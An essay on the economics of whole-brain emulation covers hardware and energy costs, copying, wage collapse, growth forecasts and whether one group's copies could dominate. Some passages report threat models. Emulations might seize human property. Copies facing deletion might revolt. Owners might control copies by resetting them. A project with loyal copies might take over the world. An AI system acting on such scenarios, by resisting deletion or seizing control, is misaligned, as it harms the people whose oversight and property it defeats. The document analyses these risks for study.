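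Older scenarios assume far higher speeds. In Bostrom's example, an emulation running at ten thousand times real time writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At five times real time, the thesis would take about 11 months. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a proposal to upload AI safety researchers and run them faster than biological humans. On the memo's hardware, each would do at most five years of work in a year.

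Physics doesn't rule out thousandfold speeds. Each step would last a tenth of a microsecond, long enough for light to travel 30 metres. Spikes also take time to travel along axons in the brain, so an emulated spike wouldn't have to reach a distant neuron by the next step. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, messages have about 76 steps to arrive on average, though some have only one. Engineers could therefore put closely connected neurons on the same chip and let spikes to distant ones take longer.

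The chips would still have to update their neurons more than a hundred times as fast as in the memo's design, and memory would have to be faster too. Neuromorphic chips might help, because they store synapses beside the circuits that use them and work mainly when spikes arrive. Intel's neuromorphic system Hala Point holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, so it would take about 1,300 of these systems to hold a human brain's synapses. Detailed neuron models are also hard to run on these chips, because the models' voltages change continuously between spikes.

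Slowing an emulation down would save little money. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains Hanson's reasoning. Halving the speed halves the computing but not the memory needed, so slowing down stops being worthwhile once memory is the main cost. Memory is already the main cost in the memo's design, so an emulation running at half speed would cost nearly as much per hour and do half as much thinking. A project short of money would do better to run it for fewer hours or keep its state in cheaper, slower memory.

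### The largest simulations so far

Researchers have simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains, but only with simple neurons and invented wiring.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed (real time = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | 27 processors | 1/4,200,000 |
| Human-scale cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer | 1/578 |
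| Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 1/65 to 1/119 |
| Macaque visual cortex, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | 1/15 |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes of LineShine | Not reported |

The Fudan team simulated about five minutes of brain activity, which takes ten hours at 1/120 of real-time speed. According to Schons, the team had to limit the model to an average of about 600 synapses per neuron, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain. Golosio and colleagues say that the Fudan program, unlike their own, doesn't store individual synapses. They project that their program could handle 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, a new European supercomputer. The largest network they ran used 1,024 GPUs.

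CerebroSim, from September 2026, has about twice as many synapses as the Fudan model. Feng and colleagues used MRI data to set the number of neurons in each region and how likely regions were to connect, then drew the individual connections at random. They left out plasticity because they think biologists don't yet know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain.

CerebroSim can save memory by recreating a neuron's synapses from a random-number formula each time the neuron fires. In a test on part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to about a fifth. Eugene Izhikevich's 2005 simulation also regenerated its connections, which let 27 processors handle a thousand trillion synapses, although simulating one second of activity took 50 days. An emulation can't use this method because a person's synapses record a lifetime of learning, which no short formula will reproduce,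 so the computer has to store them all.

A brain simulation can run far below a computer's advertised speed. CerebroSim sustained 24 quadrillion operations a second, about 1% of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used. Simulated neurons send each other huge numbers of small messages, averaging 357 bytes, while network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes.

In 2025, another team simulated a whole mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, with 26 billion synapses and 9 million neurons modeled in much more detail. The simulation used 145,728 nodes, more than any of the human-scale runs, although it had only about a ten-thousandth as many neurons.

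### From $40,000 an hour to $200

The memo's senior knowledge worker costs about $200 an hour, so the price of an emulation has to fall 200-fold to match. That takes about 7.6 halvings:

years to match the worker = log₂(40,000 ÷ 200) × years per halving

The answer depends on which trend the price follows.

| Trend | Years to double | Years for 7.6 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per dollar, as of 2008 | 1.4 | 11 |
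| Processing per dollar on ordinary computers, as of 2008 | 1.9 | 15 |
| Memory of top supercomputers, 2004–2024 | 2.2 | 17 |
| Speed of reading from memory | 2.9 | 23 |
| Speed of links between chips | 4.1 | 31 |

Only the first two rows are about prices, and Sandberg and Bostrom compiled them in 2008. The memory trend has proved too optimistic, at least for the fast memory an emulation would use. It implied that a million dollars would buy 8 petabytes by 2019. The supercomputer El Capitan has less than that, and machines of its class typically cost about $600 million. The wait could plausibly be 15 to 17 years if the price follows memory capacity, or about 30 if communication between chips becomes the bottleneck.

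The starting price matters less than the trend. If an emulation costs $80,000 an hour, its cost needs one more halving, or about two more years, to match the worker's. If the same chips can run it at five times real time, an hour of its thinking costs $8,000, and matching the worker's cost takes only 5.3 halvings.

Better software could shorten the wait. A tenfold cut in the computing needed is equivalent to 3.3 halvings in price, or six to seven years of progress if prices halve every two years. Deleting 90% of the synapses would save about that much computing, if the emulation still worked. Developers might also train a smaller neural network to imitate an emulation, a method called distillation. The memo suggests this could work for the next few seconds of somebody's behaviour, but expresses much less confidence about how a person's beliefs and memories develop over years. Developers might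 have to run the full emulation for years of simulated time to collect examples of that development.

### Few at first, or many at once

The memo uses a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. One per cent of those chips could run about 20 emulations. If emulation worked today, there would be a few dozen minds at most, and hiring one for an hour would cost about as much as hiring a senior professional for five weeks. Newspapers would cover them and scientists would study them, but very few people would lose their jobs.

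Suppose instead that emulation first works in 30 years, and that computing prices halve every two years until then. Each emulation would cost about $1.20 an hour to run, and the budget that would pay for 20 emulations today would pay for about 650,000 from the start. If emulation first worked in 15 years, the same budget would pay for about 3,600, at about $220 an hour each.

Estimates for the mouse brain suggest that computing is not the limiting technology. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, simulating a mouse brain would take 1–2 terabytes of memory, which fits on 13 to 25 H100 GPUs and costs $25 to $50 an hour. Many laboratories could afford that today, so only the scans and the brain models are missing.

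### If computing stops getting cheaper

Computing prices might level off before emulations become affordable. If prices halved four more times and then stopped falling, an emulation would cost $2,500 an hour, or $5 million for a working year of 2,000 hours. A few companies might copy an exceptional scientist at that price, but nobody would staff an office with emulations. Emulations could remain rare for decades, and a late breakthrough in neuroscience would no longer suddenly create a large supply of cheap workers.

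Hanson found it very implausible that computing would level off permanently before it could support emulation, as it does in some runs of Sandberg's model. Progress may well slow down, but a living brain does the same work with few resources, using biological parts that seem far from the best possible. It would be strange if factories could never match it. Sandberg's model also caps a project's budget at a billion dollars, however rich the world becomes.

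### Electricity

An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 20,000 of them draw up to about 14 megawatts, the power used by 700,000 living brains. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs $1,400 an hour, seven times the knowledge worker's wage, excluding the cost of the chips. Cheaper chips alone therefore can't make an emulation competitive, because its energy use also has to fall more than sevenfold.

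Electricity would also limit the number of emulations. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts on average, enough for 250,000 emulations of this kind if nobody used power for anything else. Running a thousand would take 14 gigawatts, the output of more than a dozen large nuclear reactors. A project of that size would have to build power stations and grid connections in full public view over several years.

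Emulations could become far more efficient before reaching physical limits. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. The memo's central case needs about 6 × 10^17 operations a second. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the minimum power would be less than two watts. In Sandberg's projections of past trends, computers begin to reach this limit after about 2050. After that, engineers would have to design computers that avoid erasing information, or accept slower progress. Extreme cooling would not help much, because going from room temperature to 3 degrees above absolute zero lowers the limit only a hundredfold, and the cooling itself takes energy.

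Electricity would therefore slow emulation much more if it arrived early than if it arrived late. If a breakthrough in brain modelling came after decades of progress in chips, each emulation might need so little power that existing data centres could run very many of them.

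## What would cheap copying do to work, wages and growth?

Once an emulation costs less per hour than the worker it could replace, whoever controls it has a reason to make more copies. Hanson argued that copying would push wages down towards the cost of keeping a copy running, and that the economy would grow many times faster than it does today. These effects have different causes and could arrive years apart.

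### What copying assumes

Copying an emulation requires saving its complete state while it runs and loading that state into another machine. In his 1994 essay, Hanson supposed that makers would add wiring for this purpose. Saving the state should be simple on ordinary chips, because the computer can stop between two time steps and write out every number. The file has to include unfinished changes, such as a synapse that has begun to strengthen, or the copy will lose recent memories.

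The copies also have to stay sane. Hanson expected an emulation with no connection to the world to go mad or attempt suicide, but thought crude eyes and fingers might be enough for one that wrote novels or did mathematics. Minds might also wear out after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, and employers would then have to go back to a younger backup.

Hanson's argument needs only a few people willing to be copied, or none if the law lets owners copy minds without consent. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he wrote that an emulation might be an illegal worker, a slave, a free mind that a landlord could evict, or a debtor that a lender could repossess. He thought his main economic conclusions would hold in all these cases.

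The law could still greatly change the pace of copying. In his essay series *The Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky imagines regulators who require a prepaid computing contract for every new emulation, lasting until 100 years after the template's birth. For a 40-year-old template, the contract would cover 60 years. It would cost about $21 billion at the $40,000 an hour that an emulation might cost to run today, or about $630,000 at $1.20 an hour. Karnofsky also describes the opposite rule, which lets anyone run whatever they like on a server they own. People could then force copies to work or publish them for others to abuse.

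Hanson doubted that a ban would last. Without a world government or strong treaties, some country would allow emulation, and the money at stake would create a black market elsewhere. His argument is more convincing for cheap emulations than for early ones, because an emulation that fills a data centre and draws 14 megawatts would be hard to hide from an inspector.

### The price of a copy

Suppose an emulation's file is 4 petabytes, a network link carries 400 gigabits a second, and storage costs $20 per terabyte per month. Then:

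time to send one copy = 4 × 10^15 bytes × 8 ÷ (4 × 10^11 bits per second) = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

storage = 4,000 terabytes × $20 = $80,000 a month

With a hundred such links, the transfer would take 13 minutes. A month of storage would cost as much as two hours of running the emulation on today's hardware. Copying the file is therefore cheap, and the main expense is a second set of chips to run it on. Without spare chips, a new copy must stay in storage or replace a running emulation.

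In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson guesses that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Most of the drop in cost from the first copy to the millionth would have to come from cheaper hardware.

Cheap copying also makes theft more dangerous. Hanson warned that pirates who stole a single copy of an emulation might make and enslave millions more. Emulations might respond by living in physical bodies whose skulls destroy their contents if anyone breaks in.

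### The contract lawyer

Hanson begins his wage argument with an emulation who works as a contract lawyer. She has no strong feelings about whether more people like her exist, and someone offers to pay for a copy. She will keep her job, spouse and paintings, so the copy will have to start from scratch. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for its life to be worth living.

Suppose contract lawyers earn $200,000 a year, and a copy of an emulated lawyer needs $35,000: $10,000 for electricity and upkeep, $20,000 to repay the loan that bought its hardware, and $5,000 for everything else it wants. The emulated lawyer agrees to be copied because the copy would earn far more than it needs, and she has the same reason to agree to the next copy. Each new copy competes for the same work and lowers the wage a little, until the wage reaches $35,000 and copying is no longer worthwhile. If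 another lawyer's emulation would accept $30,000, its copies take over the market and the wage falls to $30,000.

Ordinary labour markets don't behave this way, because a new lawyer takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, while a trained copy can start at once. Even if most emulations refused to be copied on such terms, copies of a few willing ones could fill the profession, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers might be copies of one template.

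Hanson named several limits to this. Emulations without good bodies would threaten programmers' jobs before janitors'. Many copies of one person would think alike, which would be a handicap in creative work, though clients might value standardised lawyers with a shared reputation. If no scanned person knew a trade, copies could borrow money to learn it, and their owners would then charge enough to recover the training costs.

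Competition is the condition most likely to fail. The wage falls to the minimum only if there are too many rival emulations for them to agree to keep it higher. If each human scan costs tens of billions of dollars, there may be only one scanned lawyer for some time. Her copies, or whoever controls them, could limit the number of copies and charge well above $35,000, much as a software company does when its program has no rival.

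With competition, copies who accept low pay and enjoy life even when it is hard would also become more common, and lenders would look for such people. Hanson thought selection would favour whatever gave a family of copies the best long-term return, including useful rest but not luxuries that failed to pay for themselves. He therefore did not expect it to produce the poorest possible workers.

Low pay might be harder for emulations to live on than some accounts suggest. *Book Review* (Alexander, 2016), a review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, describes an emulation with $10 in savings when a year of computing at normal speed costs $100. Running at a thousandth of that speed would cost 10 cents a year, which 1% interest would cover, so the emulation could retire forever. But as long as memory is the main cost, a year of slow retirement would cost nearly as much as a year of work at normal speed.

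### Who gains and who loses

Total wealth can rise while every lawyer's wage falls. Suppose 50,000 copies earning $35,000 each replace 1,000 human lawyers earning $200,000 each. The profession's total pay rises from $200 million to $1.75 billion, and clients get far more legal work at less than a fifth of the old price. Lenders and hardware makers gain too. Total pay rises only if clients buy at least 5.7 times as much work as before, but clients benefit from the lower price even if they buy less.

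A human lawyer in this example loses at least $165,000 a year. Whether she ends up richer depends on what else she owns. If she has $500,000 in a fund that keeps pace with an economy doubling every 18 months, it will grow to $8 million in six years. A colleague with no savings would get no such gain. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, according to IEEE Spectrum, so most people would start with most of their income at risk.

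Hanson writes in *The Age of Em* that humans without assets, charity or government support "are likely to starve", a passage the economist Bryan Caplan discusses in *Hanson's Predictions*. In 1994 Hanson suggested that people could protect themselves by exchanging part of their future wages for shares in investment funds. If voters demanded action, he preferred a tax on emulations and their copies to a ban, with the money going to those who would otherwise lose. He noted that if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

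All this assumes that humans keep what they own. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that emulations clever enough to run the economy would find a way to take humans' investment income. Caplan calculates in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that if each generation of emulations has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance in each calendar year is about 40%, because emulations live through millennia in that time. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" that humans would keep their wealth.

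Caplan's 0.5% is an invented figure, and the result depends heavily on how fast the emulations run. The annual risk reaches 40% at about 100 generations a year. At five times real time, roughly the limit estimated for today's hardware, a 25-year generation takes five calendar years, and the risk falls to about 0.1% a year.

### When labour becomes a kind of capital

Economists often describe production with an equation of this form:

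Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the level of technology. If a is one third, doubling the capital while labour stays the same raises output by only 26%, because each worker has more machines than they can use well. Saving and investing therefore cannot keep growth going without better technology or more workers.

Emulations change the equation because investors can buy labour. L becomes H + U, where H is human workers and U is emulations, each costing p to build. Once emulations greatly outnumber humans, H hardly matters. Investors with total wealth W get the most output by spending a share a on ordinary capital and the rest on emulations:

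Y = A × (aW)^a × ((1−a)W ÷ p)^(1−a) = B × W

B combines the constants. Doubling W now doubles output, because every new machine comes with a new worker to run it. If people reinvest a fraction s of output and nothing wears out, the economy grows at the rate s × B for as long as the inputs last. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* describes the general form of this equation, the "AK model", in which capital has no diminishing returns. B also rises as emulations get cheaper, so growth speeds up. If a is one third, halving p raises B by 59%.

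Factories have used machines for two centuries without this happening. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* points out that simple models of automation predict rising growth rates and a rising share of income for capital, but both have been roughly stable historically. Hanson's explanation is that machines have so far taken over some tasks and made the remaining human tasks more valuable. In IEEE Spectrum he compares tasks to a landscape and machines to a rising sea. Emulations would have nearly the same strengths and weaknesses as people, so many tasks would lie at about the same height, and a small further fall in the price of emulations could let them take over most of those tasks at once.

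### Hanson's cautious model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built a more cautious model, in which doubling every input less than doubles output. Its steady growth rate is:

growth = (g + αh + γd) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

Here g is the growth rate of general technology, h is the growth rate of the human population, and d is the rate at which computers get cheaper. α, β and γ are the importance of human labour, ordinary capital and computers in production. Hanson set g at 1% a year and h at 1.5%, with computer prices halving every two years. With α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, the economy grows 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years. When machines can do all human work, labour's 0.25 moves to computers, so α becomes 0 and γ becomes 0.27. Growth rises to 45% a year and the economy doubles every 18 months.

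Nearly all of that growth comes from falling computer prices. If prices halved every four years, the formula would give a doubling time of almost three years. If they stopped falling, growth would be 4.3% a year, the same as in Hanson's economy without machine intelligence. In this model, emulation raises the growth rate only if computing keeps getting cheaper after emulations arrive.

Wages in the model halve every two years, as computer prices do, but they rise if customers insist on humans for some services. Reserving 0.05 of labour's 0.25 share for such jobs lengthens the economy's doubling time from 18 months to 27, and human wages then grow with the economy. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) mentions childcare, sport, the arts and religious services as work people may still want humans to do.

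Trammell and Korinek also found more generally that wages could rise or fall. They compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as the existing population, wages need not fall in the long run, because investors build more workplaces for the larger workforce. But in another of their models, wages fall if robots improve much faster than technology in general. If emulations took the place of robots in that model, their cost halved every two years, and equipment accounted for a third of production, general productivity would have to rise by more than 11% a year to keep wages steady. The fall in wages that Hanson describes therefore depends on the rapid decline in computing prices as well as on the ability to copy workers.

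### A population that buys its own hardware

A simpler example shows how fast emulations could multiply. Suppose the hardware for one emulation costs $100,000, and the emulation earns $50,000 a year after all running costs. If its owner spends all the earnings on more hardware, the population grows at a continuous rate of 50% a year:

doubling time = ln 2 × $100,000 ÷ $50,000 = 1.4 years

If the hardware costs $10,000 and earnings stay the same, the number of emulations doubles about every seven weeks. A population of 1,000 would reach a billion in under three years, compared with almost 28 years at the higher price.

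However, earnings would fall as copies became more numerous, as they did for the contract lawyer's copies, and cheaper hardware would encourage owners to make still more. If competition reduced net earnings to $5,000 when hardware cost $10,000, the doubling time would return to 1.4 years. The seven-week rate could last only while there were still well-paid jobs for emulations to fill.

The example also assumes that a buyer can always get more chips at the same price. Once emulations were using all the spare chips, their number could grow only as fast as factories made new ones or engineers found ways to run each emulation on less hardware. A chip factory takes years to build. If chip production doubled every two years, owners with enough money to double their emulations every seven weeks would mostly bid up the price of chips.

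Wear would also slow growth. If a fifth of the hardware failed or became obsolete each year, the 1.4 years would become 2.3 years. At $10,000 and the original earnings, the same wear would add only a couple of days to the seven weeks. The example also omits taxes, new power stations and the owner's spending, so 1.4 years and seven weeks are best read as the fastest the population could grow at those prices and earnings.

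### Doubling every month

Hanson's best-known forecasts are of much faster growth than his cautious model predicts. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years before farming. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. If another transition had a similar effect, Hanson wrote, the economy would double in between a week and a month.

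His arithmetic is slightly off. Fifteen years divided by 60 is about three months, and divided by 250 it is about three weeks. A larger weakness is that the pattern is based on two transitions, one of them in prehistory. The article adds reasons to expect faster growth from emulations, including that makers could produce workers faster than parents can raise them, and that more spending on computers would speed up improvements in computing. These reasons support the forecast of faster growth, but not a doubling time of weeks.

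*The Age of Em* added evidence from manufacturing. Caplan quotes its example of 3D printers that can make about half their own parts in three days. A printer could reproduce itself in a week if the other half took equally long, or in five weeks if it took ten times longer. Alexander quotes a related estimate that machine shops and factories take one to three months to produce machines equal to their own. Hanson used these figures and the historical pattern to choose a doubling time of one month for the rest of the book.

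Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* summarises the world he described as having up to about 1,000 templates, with possibly billions or trillions of copies of each. Most copies earn just enough to pay for their hardware and energy. Humans no longer work and instead live on investments. This world lasts only a year or two before something else replaces it, perhaps an artificial superintelligence that the emulations have built.

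In *The Duplicator* (2021), Karnofsky reached similar growth rates with a different argument. He imagined a machine that instantly copies adults. For most of history, he argued, new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. That loop made growth accelerate until people began to have fewer children as they got richer. Copying would restore the loop, because more output could again lead to more people.

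Karnofsky's example starts with 100 people producing 100 units of goods. Making one duplicate takes 10 units, and the 100 people have enough ideas in a year to raise productivity by 5%. If later people have equally useful ideas at the same rate, output reaches about six times its starting level in the tenth year, 64 times in the fifteenth and 4,000 times in the eighteenth. Such an economy might double every year or even every month before it ran short of natural resources.

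Karnofsky expected digital people to have a greater effect than the duplicating machine, because digital people could also run faster and work in temporary copies. A researcher might make hundreds of copies to try different approaches to a problem, then keep the most successful one and copy it again. The argument's weak point is its assumption about ideas, which Karnofsky acknowledged may get harder to find. In that case, growth accelerates only if the number of people thinking rises faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

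### Zoning, land and chip factories

Caplan called monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argued that zoning rules alone could prevent it, as could shortages of natural resources or good locations. If emulations were bad at any essential task, humans would have to do it at human speed. Caplan would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate, and expected them to add a few percentage points a year.

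Hanson replied that people could have made the same objection to the change from foraging to farming, or from farming to industry. Obstacles delayed those changes but did not prevent them. A city or nation that removed its obstacles might quickly dominate the world, so somebody would have a strong reason to try. He added that his book was mainly about what would happen afterwards.

That is a good answer to anyone who thinks growth can never speed up again, but it does little to show that growth would reach one doubling a month, because an economy that doubled every two years would also have overcome many obstacles. If a chip factory takes two years to build and the economy doubles every month, the economy will be nearly 17 million times larger by the time the factory opens. Monthly doubling is possible only if builders can finish such factories in weeks, or if emulations no longer need them.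 The 3D-printer example shows that some machines can reproduce quickly, but the slowest essential part of the economy limits how fast the whole can grow.

Natural resources are a less severe limit in Trammell and Korinek's analysis. They note that natural resources account for less than 5% of income today, and that people use energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate that sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If land's share of income is 5% and machines can do all the work, output in their model eventually grows 20 times as fast as technology. With technology improving by 1% a year, the economy would grow 20% a year and double every three and a half years. That is far faster than today, but about 40 times slower than the monthly doubling Hanson describes.

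Alexander's main economic objection was that measured output could rise as Hanson predicted without making anyone better off. Hanson allowed for small adjustments to emulated minds, but Alexander expected competition to push employers much further. They might keep workers permanently on simulated stimulants or control their sense of reward, until the workers had no interests apart from the job. If machines also replaced investors and consumers, companies could go on building mines and factories for one another with no person benefiting.

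### Calendar years or subjective years

The estimates cover a very wide range.

| Source of the estimate | Time for the economy to double | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan | More than 7 years | Bottlenecks hold growth to less than twice today's rate |
| Trammell and Korinek | 3.5 years | Land's share is 5% and technology improves 1% a year |
| Hanson's cautious model | 18 months | Computer prices keep halving every two years |
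| Karnofsky | A year or a month | More people produce ideas faster than ideas get harder to find |
| *The Age of Em* | 1 month | Factories can reproduce themselves in weeks |

At the fast end, where the economy doubles every month, the transition would be gradual only for emulations that run very fast. *The Age of Em* allows a year or two for its whole era, which would feel like one or two thousand years to an emulation running at a thousand times real time. At five times real time, two calendar years would feel like only ten, and the economy would double 24 times in that period, so the change would be sudden for the emulation too.

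Calendar years are the better measure of whether humans have time to respond. An IEEE Spectrum article predicts that fast minds will take over positions of authority and slow human committees will lose influence. This might let institutions keep pace, but mostly by replacing the people who run them.

The whole economy would probably grow more gradually than Hanson's monthly figure, since factories and power stations take time to build. Wages could fall much sooner. Lowering the price of contract law, for example, would take only enough emulations to do the contracts, and they could run on existing chips. In the earlier case where emulation first works in 30 years, about 650,000 emulations could start at once. If each did work worth $200,000 a year, they would add $130 billion, less than 0.3% of the $50 trillion that IEEE Spectrum gave for the world's annual output in 2008. Economists might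 barely notice the change in world growth, but 650,000 new lawyers could ruin the income of human lawyers in most countries once customers started hiring them, which could take months or years.

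## Would power stay spread out, or would one group's copies dominate?

If emulations do most of the work, most income will go to whoever controls them and the computers they run on. Hanson expected many competing owners. Shulman thought a single project or state could gain control of the rest, because copies of one loyal person could cooperate better than any human organisation. Hanson and Shulman argued about this during the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, and the economist James Miller also took part.

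### Why rivals might stay close

Hanson thought the leading project would be at most about a year ahead. He could not imagine many very different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected most rivals to have suitable equipment and skills already and not need to retool before copying the approach that worked. He also expected news of a working emulation, even a very expensive one, to attract enormous investment.

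Information would also leak. Hanson argued that the greatest leads in the history of life arose because the leader was hard to copy. Humans left other animals far behind because those animals could not pick up human innovations. Farmers and manufacturers had much smaller leads because their neighbours could imitate them. Hanson accepted that a nation with a lead in emulation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after starting the Industrial Revolution, but he did not accept that it could take over.

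The leader would also be tempted to sell emulations early, because keeping them in-house would mean giving up vast revenue. Hanson therefore expected some project to start selling even if that risked more leaks.

The team that made the first emulation might not be the best at the thousands of small improvements that followed, or at dealing with suppliers, distributors and regulators. Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use computer tools to build better ones, and saw what they would look like long before most people did. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically more productive than anyone else. Hanson thought a few key insights were not enough, because useful tools also depend on many small insights from a large community of builders and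 users.

Animal emulations could test Hanson's one-year estimate. If a second laboratory emulates a mouse within months of the first, rivals will probably also be close behind in emulating humans. A gap of five years, or a method that depends on a discovery nobody else can reproduce, would be evidence against the estimate.

### How a short lead could become a large one

Shulman's post "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" argues that a short lead could be enough for one group to dominate. Once running an emulation of a skilled engineer becomes cheaper than hiring the engineer, a project can put emulations to work on improving emulation. It no longer has to compete for a small pool of human experts, and its progress depends mainly on how much hardware it has.

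Shulman described this with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving emulations. The project has h units of hardware, and each unit can run e emulated researchers. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e

and e rises as s does, because research makes the software more efficient. Suppose the project finds a way to run its emulations with 10% more efficiency. If it has 1,000 emulated researchers, it gains 100 more. If it has ten million, it gains a million. With little hardware, each discovery might add too few researchers to make up for the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Shulman expected a large enough stock of hardware to overcome this and cause an explosive improvement.

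The argument also assumes that copies of one trusted template would share aims more closely than any human workforce does, keeping the enlarged project united, and that governments would understand what was at stake. Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a project in private hands.

Researchers can test only some of this before human emulations exist. They could already measure how much more efficient brain-simulation software becomes each time the total work on it doubles, but not whether a million emulated researchers would get much more done than a thousand. An emulated engineer would also have to learn on the job, which no whole-brain model can do today. How governments treat mouse or monkey emulation projects would be early evidence of whether they would step in.

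Whether there is enough hardware for one group's copies to dominate depends on when emulation arrives. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 emulations, so no project could run a large workforce of researchers. After 30 years of prices halving every two years, the same spending would pay for about 65 million. A late, sudden arrival is therefore more likely to concentrate power. In the post "Total Tech Wars", Hanson conceded that one group could gain enormous wealth to use as it liked if it made the last modelling breakthrough when emulations already cost far less than human wages. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also concluded that emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

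### Would the leader sell?

Hanson replied that Shulman's argument rested on "a basic economic confusion". A firm that sells emulations for more than they cost becomes rich, he argued, but any other rich firm can pay for research too. Yudkowsky objected that the leader would get its researchers at wholesale prices while everybody else paid retail. Hanson answered that the real cost of using your own product is its opportunity cost, which is what a customer would have paid for it.

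Suppose an emulated engineer costs $50 an hour to run and rents for $200. If the leader assigns her to its own research, it gives up the $200 an hour a customer would pay, which is the same amount a rival would pay to hire her. Hanson argued that if buying from yourself were a big advantage, firms would join together in huge cooperatives to get it. In practice, conglomerates often work better after being broken up.

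Shulman answered that as long as only the leader knew how to make cheap emulations, its spending on research would bring far higher returns than its rivals' spending. Selling emulations might reveal the secret and turn the leader's monopoly markets into competitive ones. Even a firm that cared only about profit might prefer to improve its emulations before selling them.

Miller defended Hanson on one point, arguing that a rival with a worse design but good long-term prospects could borrow as much as it needed, so the leader would have no financial advantage. Shulman replied that lenders would have to believe both that courts could still make the borrower repay and that no government would seize the firm.

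Opportunity cost works as a reply to Shulman only if the leader rents out its engineers, so that everyone can buy an hour of their work for $200. Otherwise, a rival has to hire from the small pool of human experts, and no amount of borrowing would quickly turn a few hundred people into a million. The leader also gives up less than $200 an hour per engineer by keeping a million of them, because renting them all out would drive the price down. Yudkowsky pointed out that many information companies keep their code private and sell services instead. An emulation company could similarly rent out lawyers and keep its engineers, earning revenue without helping its rivals catch up.

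### Twins and loyal copies

How much a project leaks depends partly on who works on it. Shulman noted that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for months or longer. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, kept its secrets from Nazi Germany better than from the Soviet Union, because many nuclear scientists sympathised with communism. A project staffed by copies of a few carefully chosen people might have no one who sympathises with a rival.

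Hanson expected companies to select people to copy based on their sanity and earning power, and saw no reason why such people would be unusually loyal. He also doubted that copies would stay united: "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" Shulman replied that the copies would know what they stood to lose if their group broke up. He added that the project running them could test them thoroughly and keep resetting them to saved versions before experience changed their aims.

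Twins are an imperfect comparison, since they never had the same memories, but they show that similar people can want incompatible things. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, say that copying produces a united group if the original's goals do not refer to itself. Two copies of someone who wants to end malaria want the same outcome, whereas two copies of someone who wants to be chief executive would compete for the job. Researchers could settle whether copies stay united by separating them for a day, a month and a year, then giving them decisions in which their interests conflict, but only once human emulations exist.

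Shulman had a better argument against Hanson's picture of peaceful competition. When wages barely cover the rent on hardware, a template that is 2% more productive can pay slightly more rent and take over the chips. Millions of copies of the older template would then face deletion. If they accepted this, their owners must have very effective ways of controlling emulations, and an ambitious state could use the same methods to take over the world. If they refused, they might revolt, and the human owners would lose the hardware.

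Hanson replied that people in poor societies have often accepted early death and extreme inequality without living under totalitarian rule. Owners could offer obsolete emulations a cheap retirement at slow speed, introduce new versions gradually and avoid templates that had rebelled in tests. He thought such measures would no more create a world dictatorship than repossessing cars does. Shulman then asked how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead could use these measures to take control, and Hanson answered without giving a probability. He had shown that owners could keep order without ruling the world, but a state that wanted to rule it could use the same measures.

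### Miller's race between states

In the post "Billion Dollar Bots", Miller expected emulation to start a race even if the first emulation ran on hardware worth billions and took perhaps ten seconds to think what a human thinks in one. Everyone would see that falling computer prices would eventually make emulations cheap enough to transform society, so governments would spend trillions trying to reach that point first and take safety risks they would otherwise avoid.

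Miller compared the American and Chinese militaries to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly although both would be better off cooperating. With invented scores, where higher is better and state A's score comes first:

| | State B is careful | State B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **State A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

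A scores one point more by rushing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both rush and each scores 1 instead of 3.

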